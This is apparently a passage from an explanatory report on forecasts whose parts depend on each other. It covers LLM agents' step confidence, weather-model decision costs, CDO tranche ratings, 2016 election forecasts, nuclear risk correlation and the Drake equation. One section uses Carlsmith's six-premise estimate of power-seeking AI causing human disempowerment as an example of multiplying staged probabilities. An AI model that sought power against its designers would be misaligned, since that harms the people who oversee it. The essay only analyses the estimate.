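For Llama, the interval in the first row includes zero. About 96% of steps pass that test, so there are few failures to correlate. With the stricter definitions, the dependence is clear for both models. Labeling the outcomes in a recorded run requires choosing a definition, and a different choice can change the measured dependence tenfold. An artificial benchmark avoids this problem because the experimenter defines the outcomes before anyone predicts them.

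The label also affects whether an agent seems overconfident. Under the lenient definition, both household agents were underconfident about their steps by 11 to 31 points, but overconfident about the whole task at late steps. On the chained questions, agents were overconfident about their steps. A correction learned for one kind of confidence or task could therefore worsen calibration on another.

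The labels also show that the first mistake came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models' average confidence in the mistaken action was about 85%. In roughly 60% of the runs with a mistake, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake. But only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because recovering had used up too many steps.

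A run can also fail without any mistakes. Of Qwen's 512 runs, 311 had no mistake by the planner's measure, but judging by the reported rates, about 70 of these still failed. A step that leaves the agent no closer to its goal counts as successful but uses up one of the 50 steps. Even a perfectly calculated probability that every step succeeds would therefore be 61% for a random run, while the agent completes 51% of its tasks.

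## Forecasts checked against outcomes in weather, credit and elections

Weather services, credit-rating agencies and election forecasters publish probabilities that other people use to compute valuations. Nobody knows the true probabilities in these fields, so the forecasts can only be checked against outcomes. Weather forecasts can be checked every day, but credit crises and presidential elections are rare, so their outcomes give only limited evidence about whether the forecasts were calibrated.

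### Two weather models and a frost decision

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares two models' forecasts of Europe's weather in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. IFS ENS, the operational system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, simulates the physics of the atmosphere 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather, generates 50 possible states of the next day's atmosphere and extends each one a day at a time.

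In the main task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop from frost. The plants die at or below a temperature $\theta$ and are safe at $\theta+3$ degrees, and damage falls linearly in between. The loss is $10r$ if an unprotected crop dies and $10(1-r)$ if she protects a crop that was safe anyway, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. If $d$ is the average damage across the 50 runs, her expected loss is $10rd$ without protection and $10(1-r)(1-d)$ with it, so she protects the crop when $d$ exceeds $1-r$.

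Suppose $\theta=0$ and $r=0.6$, and 15 runs give −1 degrees, 20 give 1.5 and 15 give 5. The average damage is 0.5. The farmer expects to lose 3 without protection and 2 with it, so she protects her crop. Raeth and Ludwig varied $\theta$ from −4 to 4 degrees, along with $r$, to represent farmers with different crops and costs. They built a similar task for heat warnings, with thresholds from 30 to 38 degrees. In a third task, a wind-farm operator promises one of ten levels of output, or switches off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

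They compared these costs with the standard score for forecasts of a quantity, the continuous ranked probability score. For a forecast $F$ and an outcome $Y$, it is

$$\int\big(F(y)-\mathbf 1\{Y\le y\}\big)^2\,dy,$$

which adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the quantity be at most $y$?" over every cutoff $y$. Lower is better.

| Task | Days ahead | Forecast scores | Costs with ArchesWeatherGen, compared with IFS ENS |
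|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low thresholds | 15 | similar | up to 15% lower |
| Frost, high thresholds | 15 | similar | up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high thresholds | 10 | similar | up to 9% lower |
| Wind power | 1 | IFS ENS slightly better | slightly lower |

A farmer with hardy plants should therefore choose one model and a farmer with delicate plants the other, although the two models score almost the same. The score gives weight to every cutoff, so two models can tie overall while one is better at the cold end and the other near freezing. Each farmer's decision depends on only a few degrees of that range. The wind task uses nearly the whole range of wind speeds, which is probably why the models differed little there. A general warm or cold bias probably doesn't explain the frost results. The checks showed no such bias 10 to 15 days ahead, where the differences were largest, and the differences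 remained when both mistakes cost the same.

Raeth and Ludwig also report a "cost gap" between expected and actual costs, which was up to 19% smaller for ArchesWeatherGen on some frost tasks and up to 15% larger on others. This is weaker evidence than the costs themselves because, unlike the reliability gap, it averages the absolute gaps of single forecasts, which even a calibrated forecaster can't avoid. Ada's listeners expect to lose 0.7 every day and lose 0 or 1, so their average daily gap is 0.42. Ben's listeners have a larger average gap, 0.52, even though they lose half as much in total.

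The percentages in the table are the largest found over a range of settings, so a typical user would see smaller differences. Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions because they could find no published ones. They also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, which could account for part of the difference. Each task depends on one quantity at one place and time, so the tasks do not test how well the models predict events that occur together. For example, a road authority with one gritting crew for ten towns would also need to know how often the towns freeze on the same night.

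### Cutting a pool of loans into tranches

Before 2008, banks sold investments whose value depended almost entirely on such joint outcomes. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two loans. Each pays 1, or nothing if the borrower defaults, which happens 10% of the time. A bank pools the loans and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first loss, so it pays nothing if either loan defaults. The senior tranche pays 1 unless both default.

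If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time, so the bank has turned two risky loans into a safe investment. If the loans always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than a single loan. With a correlation of $\rho$, its failure probability is $0.01+0.09\rho$. The junior tranche fails 19% of the time if the loans are independent and 10% if they always default together. The expected number of failed tranches is 0.2 in every case, so the correlation changes how losses are divided between the tranches but not their average total.

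The rating can also be wrong because the loans are riskier than the agency thinks. These are the senior tranche's chances of failure:

| Chance that each loan defaults | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |

An agency that assumes a 10% default rate and independent defaults understates the risk fourfold if only the default rate is wrong, 5.5-fold if only the independence assumption is wrong, and twelvefold if both are wrong.

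Larger pools allow a bank to create more highly rated tranches, and it can then pool the weaker tranches and divide them again. Coval and colleagues simulated both rounds, starting with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years and would lose half its value if it did. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, a middle tranche absorbed the next 6%, and the senior tranche took the rest, so it lost money only if more than 24 bonds defaulted. In the second round, they combined the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool at the same points.

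They then changed one assumption at a time and recorded the ratings. The scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and CC to C, and BBB is the lowest grade that counts as a sound investment. The table leaves out the plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Default 5%, correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Default 7.5% | Default 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
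| First round, middle | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Second round, middle | AAA | B | C | BBB | below the scale |

Doubling the correlation lowered the first-round senior tranche's rating about as much as doubling the default rate did. Doubling the default rate reduced the tranche's expected payoff by only 0.01%, but high ratings differ so little in risk that a tiny change moves a bond several grades. The expected payoff of the second-round middle tranche fell much more, by 25% when the correlation went from 0.2 to 0.6 and by half when the default rate went from 5% to 10%.

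The second-round senior tranche looks robust partly because the simulation always treated defaults in different pools as independent, whereas real pools of American mortgages all depended on the same housing market.

### What the agencies predicted and what happened

Most of the second-round products, known as collateralised debt obligations or CDOs, contained tranches of subprime mortgage pools, which were loans to borrowers with poor credit. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, sets the three-year default rates that the agency Standard & Poor's assumed for mortgage tranches in June 2006 beside the defaults that had occurred by July 2009 among subprime tranches issued from 2005 to 2007:

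| Rating | Assumed | Realised | Realised as a multiple of assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 13 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

Rating agencies downgraded many AAA tranches of the mortgage pools, but few defaulted. The AAA tranches of CDOs did far worse. In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) traced 727 of these CDOs, worth \$641 billion when issued, and estimated total losses of \$420 billion, most of which had already occurred. The safest AAA tranches lost 55% of their value on average, and the AAA tranches just below them lost 80%.

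Both kinds of AAA tranche rested on mortgages, but to rate the CDOs, the agencies also had to assume how often BBB tranches from different pools would fail together. Standard & Poor's set the correlation between these tranches at 0.3, partly to match an earlier practice for corporate loans, and Moody's used a similar figure. These correlations are between hidden variables that determine default in the agencies' models, so they aren't directly comparable with the $\rho$ of the two-loan example. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a value of 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to create CDOs from BBB tranches.

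The agencies had counted diversification twice. A mortgage pool already contains thousands of loans from different regions, so individual borrowers' bad luck averages out within it. The remaining risk is mostly that house prices fall everywhere, and combining pools doesn't reduce that. Around 2006, some specialists at one agency simulated the mortgages underneath the tranches directly and found a correlation of about 0.8. They weren't responsible for rating these CDOs, considered their method simplistic and never wrote it up. Many of the CDOs also held the same bonds. Cordell and colleagues count 36,901 appearances of 5,496 subprime BBB bonds in the 727 CDOs, either directly or through side bets on their default.

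Subjective adjustments to the model's results added a further error. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* examined 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and found that their AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the rating agency's model implied. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later performed worse. The ratings could therefore still have been wrong even if the model had used the correct correlation.

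### Separating the two errors

To separate the effect of wrong default rates from that of wrong dependence, consider a CDO made of BBB− tranches whose AAA part is safe until a quarter of them fail, and suppose that a failed tranche pays nothing. If the assumed default rate of 0.881% was right, the pool loses 0.881% on average, so it can lose more than 25% at most $0.881/25\approx3.5\%$ of the time, however the tranches depend on each other. If there were many tranches and they failed independently, such a loss would practically never happen. An error in dependence alone could therefore raise the chance of failure from almost zero to 3.5%, which is much too high for an AAA rating but still leaves failure unlikely.

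If instead each tranche had a 67% chance of failure, dependence would hardly matter. About two thirds of the pool would fail even if failures were independent, so the AAA part would almost certainly fail.

But the realised 67% comes from a single fall in house prices that hit all the tranches at once, so it does not estimate the probability that the agency should have stated in 2006. Suppose that such a fall has a chance $c$ in any three-year period, that tranches then default at the rates in the table, and that they never default otherwise. The correct probability for a BBB− tranche is then $0.6667c$. If $c$ is about 1.3%, the agency's figure of 0.881% was right, and the thousands of defaults came from one unlikely event.

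The other rows make that defence hard to believe. For the A row to be right as well, $c$ would have to be 0.3%, or about one crash in a thousand years, but American house prices had already collapsed in the 1930s. If $c$ was 5%, the assumed rates were about four times too low for BBB− tranches and 17 times too low for A tranches. The size of the error therefore depends on $c$, and the crisis shows only that $c$ was not zero.

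Evidence from before the crash also suggests that the default rates were too low. Cordell and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis by the bank Lehman Brothers, which concluded that new BBB tranches risked a downgrade even if house prices grew by 5% a year.

The earlier data on how mortgage losses moved together were misleading for the same reason. MacKenzie cites an estimate that losses on pairs of mortgage pools had a correlation of only 0.06 from 1995 to 2002. House prices did not fall nationally in those years, so the data contained almost no information about how pools behave during a national fall, and adding more pools from the same years would not have helped.

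### The 2016 presidential election

Forecasters of American presidential elections face a similar calculation. A candidate wins by carrying enough states, and the polls in each state may be wrong. On the eve of the 2016 election, the forecasters agreed that Hillary Clinton was ahead of Donald Trump but disagreed about how safe her lead was:

| Forecaster | Clinton's chance | Trump's chance |
|---|---|---|
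| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* | 85% | 15% |
| HuffPost | 98% | 2% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 1% |

All four relied on largely the same polls. A major difference was how strongly they correlated polling errors across states. A candidate who trails in many states needs several upsets at once, which is plausible if one mistake affects all the polls and very unlikely if each state's error is independent. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 21% chance in Michigan, 23% in Pennsylvania and 17% in Wisconsin. His chance of winning all three would be 0.8% if the errors were independent, but could be as high as 17% if they always coincided.

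Nate Silver, who ran FiveThirtyEight, had measured the effect on his own forecast two weeks earlier, when it gave Clinton a roughly 85% chance of winning. When he kept the size of each state's error but made the errors independent, her chance rose to 99.8%. He noted that most of his rivals also allowed for some correlation, but apparently less than he did.

The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, included a polling error common to all states in its calculation but assumed that it would be small. Suppose that a candidate leads by 2.5 points in the state that will decide the election, and that the shared error follows a normal distribution. With the same state polls, her chance of winning is 99% if the standard deviation of the error is 1 point and 80% if it is 3 points.

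Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, although FiveThirtyEight had Clinton ahead by about 4 to 5 points in all three. Trump won all five states where FiveThirtyEight's favourite lost. A review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that state polls had missed the margin by 5.1 points on average. One cause was that many pollsters had not adjusted for education. Graduates were more likely to answer surveys and to support Clinton, so the same flaw inflated her support in polls across many states.

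Wang acknowledged afterwards that he had set the shared error too low. Many pollsters began to adjust for education. In 2020, *The New York Times* published no odds for the presidential race and instead showed what each state's polls would imply if they were as wrong as in 2016. *The Economist* published a new forecast by Andrew Gelman, Merlin Heidemanns and Elliott Morris that included a term for polling errors shared by similar states.

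Adjusting for education did not remove the shared error. The 2020 polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by about 4 points, and the association's next review could not determine why. FiveThirtyEight had given Biden an 89% chance of winning and *The Economist* 97%. He won, but the decisive states were close. Forecasters also disagreed about how to model the dependence between states. Shortly before the vote, Gelman pointed out that in FiveThirtyEight's simulations a better result for Trump in Mississippi tended to go with a worse one in Washington state. Gelman thought this implausible, and checking each state's forecast separately would not have revealed the correlation.

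The 2016 result is strong evidence against the most confident forecasts. It was 29 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Princeton's, and about 14 times as probable as under HuffPost's. It barely distinguishes FiveThirtyEight's forecast of 29% from the 15% in *The New York Times*, because it was only about twice as probable under the first. If 29% was right and the same two forecasts recurred at every election, it would take about 47 elections, or 188 years, before the results typically favoured 29% over 15% by a factor of 20. Counting the 50 states as separate tests would shorten the wait only if their errors were independent, which is the assumption in dispute.

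## Risk estimates that multiply uncertain factors

Some forecasts concern events much rarer than presidential elections. Suppose analysts estimate that each nuclear reactor has a one in 100,000 chance of core damage per year. With 400 reactors running, we would expect about one accident every 250 years, so the accident record can't show whether the estimate is right or several times too low. Analysts therefore calculate such probabilities from component quantities they can estimate, mostly by multiplying, and outcomes seldom reveal a mistake in the multiplication.

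### Two pumps and one failure rate

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would damage a reactor's core, estimate the probability of each combination, and add up the probabilities. Suppose one combination is the failure of two identical backup pumps. Pumps rarely fail, so analysts estimate the failure rate from the records of all similar pumps and describe their remaining uncertainty with a probability distribution.

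Both pumps therefore share one unknown rate, $X$. If they fail independently at any given rate, the chance that both fail is $X^2$, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2]=(\mathbb{E}[X])^2+\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Multiplying the two mean rates gives only the first term and omits the variance. Engineers call the source of that variance term the state-of-knowledge correlation. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credit Apostolakis and Kaplan with describing it in 1981. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20 parts from one batch, but here the product is the chance of a disaster, so multiplying the means makes the plant look safer than it is.

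Drouin and colleagues use data from the 1981 paper for two valves that must both fail. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015, so multiplying the two means gives 2.3 in a million. The correct mean probability that both fail is 6.0 in a million, 2.7 times as high.

The error grows with the doubt about the rate. Suppose the rate has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The 95th percentile is then $e^{1.645\sigma}$ times the median. If that ratio is 10, $\sigma=\ln 10/1.645\approx1.40$. With a median of $m$, the mean of $X$ is $m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and the mean of $X^2$ is $m^2e^{2\sigma^2}$, so

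$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{(\mathbb{E}[X])^2}=e^{\sigma^2}\approx7.1.$$

If the median rate is 2 failures per 1,000 demands, the product rule gives a joint failure probability of 28 in a million, but the correct mean is about 200 in a million. Even at the higher figure, the pair would fail together only about once in 5,000 demands, so the records from a single plant might never reveal the error.

For three identical components the ratio is $e^{3\sigma^2}$, which is far larger. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, has estimated how large a share of a plant's total risk such combinations can have before the correlation raises the total by 10%. The last two columns give these limits, from EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008):

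| 95th percentile ÷ median | Correct mean ÷ product, two components | Correct mean ÷ product, three components | Largest share, two components | Largest share, three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 18% | 3% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 7.1 | about 360 | 2% | much less than 1% |

In several sample models of whole plants, EPRI found that the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. Most of the important combinations in a typical model don't depend on several components with the same uncertain rate. The effect can still be significant for particular accidents, and EPRI gives the example of several valves that separate the reactor's cooling system from other pipes rupturing simultaneously.

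Analysts also have to allow for common-cause failures, such as a flood that stops both pumps. These make the pumps dependent even when the failure rate is known exactly. Drouin and colleagues warn that including one kind of dependence in a model doesn't account for the other.

### What the US guidance requires

The NRC compares the mean of a plant's estimated risk with the agency's limits, so an understated mean can make an unacceptable plant look acceptable. The engineering standard for these assessments defines three levels of thoroughness. Under Drouin and colleagues' guidance, analysts at every level must determine whether the state-of-knowledge correlation matters in the accident sequences that contribute most to the risk. If it does, they must carry the distributions of the important inputs through the model, drawing a single value for a shared failure rate in each simulated run and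 using it for every component that shares the rate. At the highest level, they must carry the distributions of all inputs through the model, whether or not the correlation matters. They may rely on single-number estimates throughout only at the lowest level, and only if the correlation doesn't matter.

Checking whether the correlation matters can take as much work as including it, so both the NRC and EPRI prefer that analysts include it. The NRC explains in its 2013 draft that only laws, regulations, licences and orders are binding, so the guidance has no legal force of its own.

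Calculating with single numbers can also leave accidents out of the model. A full assessment has so many combinations that the software discards those below a cutoff, for example one in a billion per year. If the product rule puts two pumps' contribution at half the cutoff and the correct figure is 7.1 times that, the software discards a combination that is about 3.5 times the cutoff.

In the two-pump example, the squared rate has a 92% chance of being below its mean of 200 in a million, because a few very high possible rates pull the mean up. A manager who asks how dangerous the pumps probably are will get a lower answer from the median, 4 in a million. But someone weighing the cost of a third pump against the expected damage needs the mean, because the unlikely high rates account for most of the expected accidents.

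### Nine factors and an empty galaxy

Uncertainty shared between factors raises the mean of their product. When the factors are unrelated, uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged but changes other features of the result. The best-known example is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate the number $N$ of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. It multiplies together the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

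Many people have put their best guess for each factor into the Drake equation and found that the galaxy should be full of civilisations. The conflict between this result and the silence we observe is known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the conflict comes from treating the guesses as certain.

Sandberg and colleagues give a toy case with nine factors, whose product is the chance that a given star has a civilisation. The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Each has a mean of 0.1, so the product of the means is one in a billion. If we use that product as the chance for every star, we would expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of none would be $e^{-100}$, or $3.7\times10^{-44}$. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random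 instead, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

The mean is still 100, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. But the median falls to about 9. Only 18% of the draws give an expected number above 100, and they account for 87% of the mean. The expected number can be as high as 51,200, when every factor is 0.2, but it is below 1 in a quarter of the draws.

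The chance of an empty galaxy depends on those low draws. Given an expected number $N$, the chance is about $e^{-N}$, which is close to 1 when $N$ is small and practically zero when $N$ is 100 or 50,000. The correct probability is the average of $e^{-N}$ over all draws. Because $e^{-N}$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this average exceeds $e^{-100}$, here by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

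Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) makes the same point with a coin flip. If God creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none besides ours on tails, the mean is five billion, but seeing no others is unsurprising because tails has a 50% chance.

Dependence between the factors would change the mean as well. Suppose all nine factors had to take the same unknown value, as the two pumps do:

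| What the calculation assumes | Mean number | Median number | Chance of an empty galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every factor is exactly 0.1 | 100 | 100 | $3.7\times10^{-44}$ |
| Nine unrelated uncertain factors | 100 | 9 | 21% |
| One uncertain value, used nine times | 5,120 | 100 | 28% |

Sandberg and colleagues treat the real factors as unrelated. They tested two possible links between them, the spread of life between planets and bursts of radiation that sterilise many planets at once, and found only modest effects.

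### How the real factors come out

Sandberg and colleagues built distributions for the actual Drake equation in two ways. They first collected dozens of published estimates, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations, and recombined them by drawing each factor at random from the values researchers had proposed for it. Then they chose their own ranges. Most factors span one to three orders of magnitude, but the lifetime of a civilisation runs from 100 to ten billion years. The origin of life is far more uncertain, with a typical rate of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

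| Distributions | Mean number | Median number | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

In both rows, the mean is in the tens of millions, yet there is a substantial chance that we are alone. The first row is less reliable than it looks because it uses disagreement among researchers to measure their uncertainty. That disagreement may be too small if researchers repeat one another's guesses, or too large if nobody seriously defended the extreme estimates.

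A survey of 1,000 stars that found no other civilisation would raise the 52% only to 53%. The absence of any sign that another civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy would raise it to 99.6%, but only if we assume that civilisations would spread and that we would notice. Those assumptions are uncertain in the same way as the ones already in the calculation.

The silence also shifts the most uncertain factor the most. Depending on the evidence used, it lowers the median for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, but cuts the median lifetime of a civilisation by at most about half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only weak evidence that humanity will soon die out, because rare life explains it more readily than short-lived civilisations do. They add that this would change if the uncertainty about the earlier steps were less than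 seven orders of magnitude.

### Objections to the Drake calculation

Critics object that one factor almost entirely determines the result. Sandberg and colleagues' own check supports this, since uncertainty about the origin of life alone still gives a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy when every other factor is fixed at its most optimistic published value. The result for the whole universe is sensitive to the width of the origin-of-life distribution. If between 1% and 100% of habitable planets develop life, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and the other ranges stay the same, the expected number of civilizations per galaxy can't fall below $10^{-7}$. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe then drops from 38% to zero, while the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is still about 20%. Reducing the original distribution's standard deviation from 50 orders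 of magnitude to 5 lowers the 38% to about 1%.

Sandberg and colleagues reply that a narrow range needs a justification, and that nobody can yet give one from biology. The most obvious justification is that life appeared early on Earth, but they consider this weak evidence because observers can only arise where life did. Their argument is strongest for the galaxy, where a 20% chance of being alone is enough to remove the paradox. The chance remains that high even under assumptions about life much more optimistic than theirs.

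Another objection is that a fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so extra doubt mostly spreads the answer downwards. Discovering a new way for life to begin might make researchers less sure of the rate and so, absurdly, make an empty galaxy look more likely. To avoid this, they should also shift the distribution up, since a second route to life adds to the rate. But in Sandberg and colleagues' model, raising the typical rate by ten orders of magnitude hardly matters, because the distribution extends so much further down. Someone who doubts their result therefore has to dispute the width of the distribution rather than its centre.

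Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar view without estimating the separate factors. They combine everything that creates civilisations into a birth rate for each possible site and everything that ends them into a death rate. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of births to deaths, the fraction of sites occupied in the long run is

$$F=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

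$F$ lies between 10% and 90% only if $\lambda$ lies between 1/9 and 9, a range of less than two orders of magnitude. If $\lambda$ could lie anywhere within 20 orders of magnitude centred on 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the chance of that is only about 10%. The universe is then probably either almost full or almost empty, and Kipping and Lewis argue that the evidence rules out a full one. Their argument also depends on a prior, but a different one.

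Our own existence might count as evidence too. A commenter on Slate Star Codex imagines that 50% of universes with life have one civilisation, 40% have ten, 9% have a thousand and 1% have a million. More than 99% of civilisations are then in the universes with a million, so a civilisation that reasoned as if it were a random one would expect to share its universe with many others. Kipping and Lewis consider our existence useless as evidence, since we couldn't have observed anything else. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Sandberg and colleagues don't adjust their figures for our existence.

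Even if there is no Fermi paradox, we still don't know which factor is small. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) uses a model with eight parameters and counts every combination that makes contact at most 5% likely as a solution. These solutions form a continuum without pronounced clusters, although catastrophes that wipe out all life on a planet tend to be frequent in them. In some solutions, civilisations that reach space last only a few decades, while in others advanced life rarely arises.

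### A catastrophe in six steps

Some risks have neither failure records nor a sky to survey. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems pursuing power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

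| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that have advanced abilities and plan strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
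| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities is exact by the chain rule because they are conditional, but the product is still sensitive to small changes in them. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the total. In 2022 Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

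David Froolow's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) applies Sandberg and colleagues' approach to the same six steps. Froolow surveyed people for their probabilities, treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about each step, and simulated the product. His best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The analogy with the empty galaxy fails in one respect. The chance of an empty galaxy is a nonlinear function of the uncertain number $N$, so replacing $N$ by its mean gives the wrong answer, whereas the chance of a catastrophe is the mean of the possible risks. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 41%. The median risk is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds, the kind of average behind Froolow's 1.6%, corresponds to a risk of 1.5%. But the probability of catastrophe is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.41=5\%$,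 and anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it should use that figure. If the probabilities of the steps are independent of each other, making each one more uncertain without changing its mean does not change the probability of catastrophe.

The spread does matter for research. If a cheap study could show which of the two worlds we live in, it would be worth doing before paying for protection needed only in the second. This is the practical lesson of Froolow's essay, and it holds even if 1.6% is the wrong summary.

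### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that breaking an event into many stages can make almost anything look improbable, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, had about a 2% chance of getting it. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%.

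Yudkowsky identifies several errors people can make when they multiply the probabilities of successive stages. They may forget to raise the probabilities of later stages after assuming that the earlier ones happened. They also tend to avoid probabilities near 100%, and they may leave out other routes to the same result.

The first mistake is to treat stages as independent when they share a source of uncertainty, as parts from one batch do. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to two views, one in which each of five stages has a 90% chance of success and one in which each has a 30% chance. Multiplying the 60% averages gives an 8% chance that all five succeed, but the correct answer is 30%. Each success is evidence for the first view, so the conditional probability of success rises from 60% at the first stage to 89% at the fifth. Similarly, a candidate who has survived three stages that he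 was expected to fail has probably been underestimated.

Underestimates caused by reluctance to state high probabilities compound in the same way. If six stages each have a 98% probability and a cautious person estimates 80% for each, the product is 26% instead of 89%.

A defender of Carlsmith's method can reply that he stated every probability conditionally, so critics must be claiming that he didn't raise the later ones enough. Readers can check that claim by asking how likely they would find the fifth premise if the first four had come true. His figure leaves out other routes to catastrophe, since it covers only those that pass through all six premises before 2070, so it is a lower limit on the total risk from AI if the six numbers are right. A person can also estimate the whole probability directly, or merge several stages into one, and look for the cause if the answers differ.

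When a forecast is divided into stages, the product of the stages' probabilities can also be far too high if those probabilities are too high, as the language model's were in the experiment on chains of four questions.

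## Methods for carrying uncertainty through a calculation

A planner who distrusts the product rule can instead model how the parts of her plan vary together and carry that uncertainty through the calculation, which is called propagation. Alternatively, she can calibrate the final result directly against past outcomes.

Suppose a decision-maker has a plan with three stages, all of which must succeed, and each has a calibrated success probability of 0.8. Completing the plan is worth 100, and an attempt costs 54. If she treats the stages as independent, the plan's success probability is $0.8^3=0.512$, so she values an attempt at 51.2 and declines. The Fréchet bounds, which assume nothing about dependence, put the probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An attempt could then be worth anywhere from 40 to 80, so the bounds do not settle whether she should make it.

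In truth there are two equally common kinds of occasion. On good occasions every stage succeeds at a rate of 0.95, and on bad ones at a rate of 0.65. The stages are independent given the kind of occasion, but she can't tell in advance which kind she faces. The chance that all three succeed is

$$\tfrac12\times0.95^3+\tfrac12\times0.65^3=0.566,$$

so an attempt gains 2.6 on average.

### Monte Carlo simulation

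A Monte Carlo simulation draws random values for all the uncertain quantities from their joint distribution, does the calculation with them, and repeats this thousands of times. For this plan, each round picks a good or bad occasion at random, simulates the three stages at that occasion's success rate, and records whether all three succeeded. After 10,000 rounds, the share of successes will be about 0.566, with a standard error of 0.005. Averaging $\theta^3$ over the drawn rates $\theta$, without simulating the stages, gives the same precision with about a third as many rounds.

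The easiest mistake is to draw a new rate for each stage. Each stage still succeeds 80% of the time, but the simulation converges on 0.512, the probability that all three stages succeed if they are independent. For this reason, the nuclear guidance on shared failure rates requires a single draw per round.

The simulation can evaluate any result that depends on the stages. If two successes out of three were enough, the same rounds would give a 0.856 chance of overall success, whereas assuming the stages are independent would give 0.896.

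More rounds can't correct a wrong joint distribution. The answer would be 0.536 if the two rates were 0.9 and 0.7, and 0.608 if they were 1 and 0.6, but all three versions give each stage a calibrated probability of 0.8. Telling them apart requires records of stages that ran on the same occasion. The correlation between two stages here is 0.14, and a sample correlation of that size would need about 200 occasions to be two standard errors above zero.

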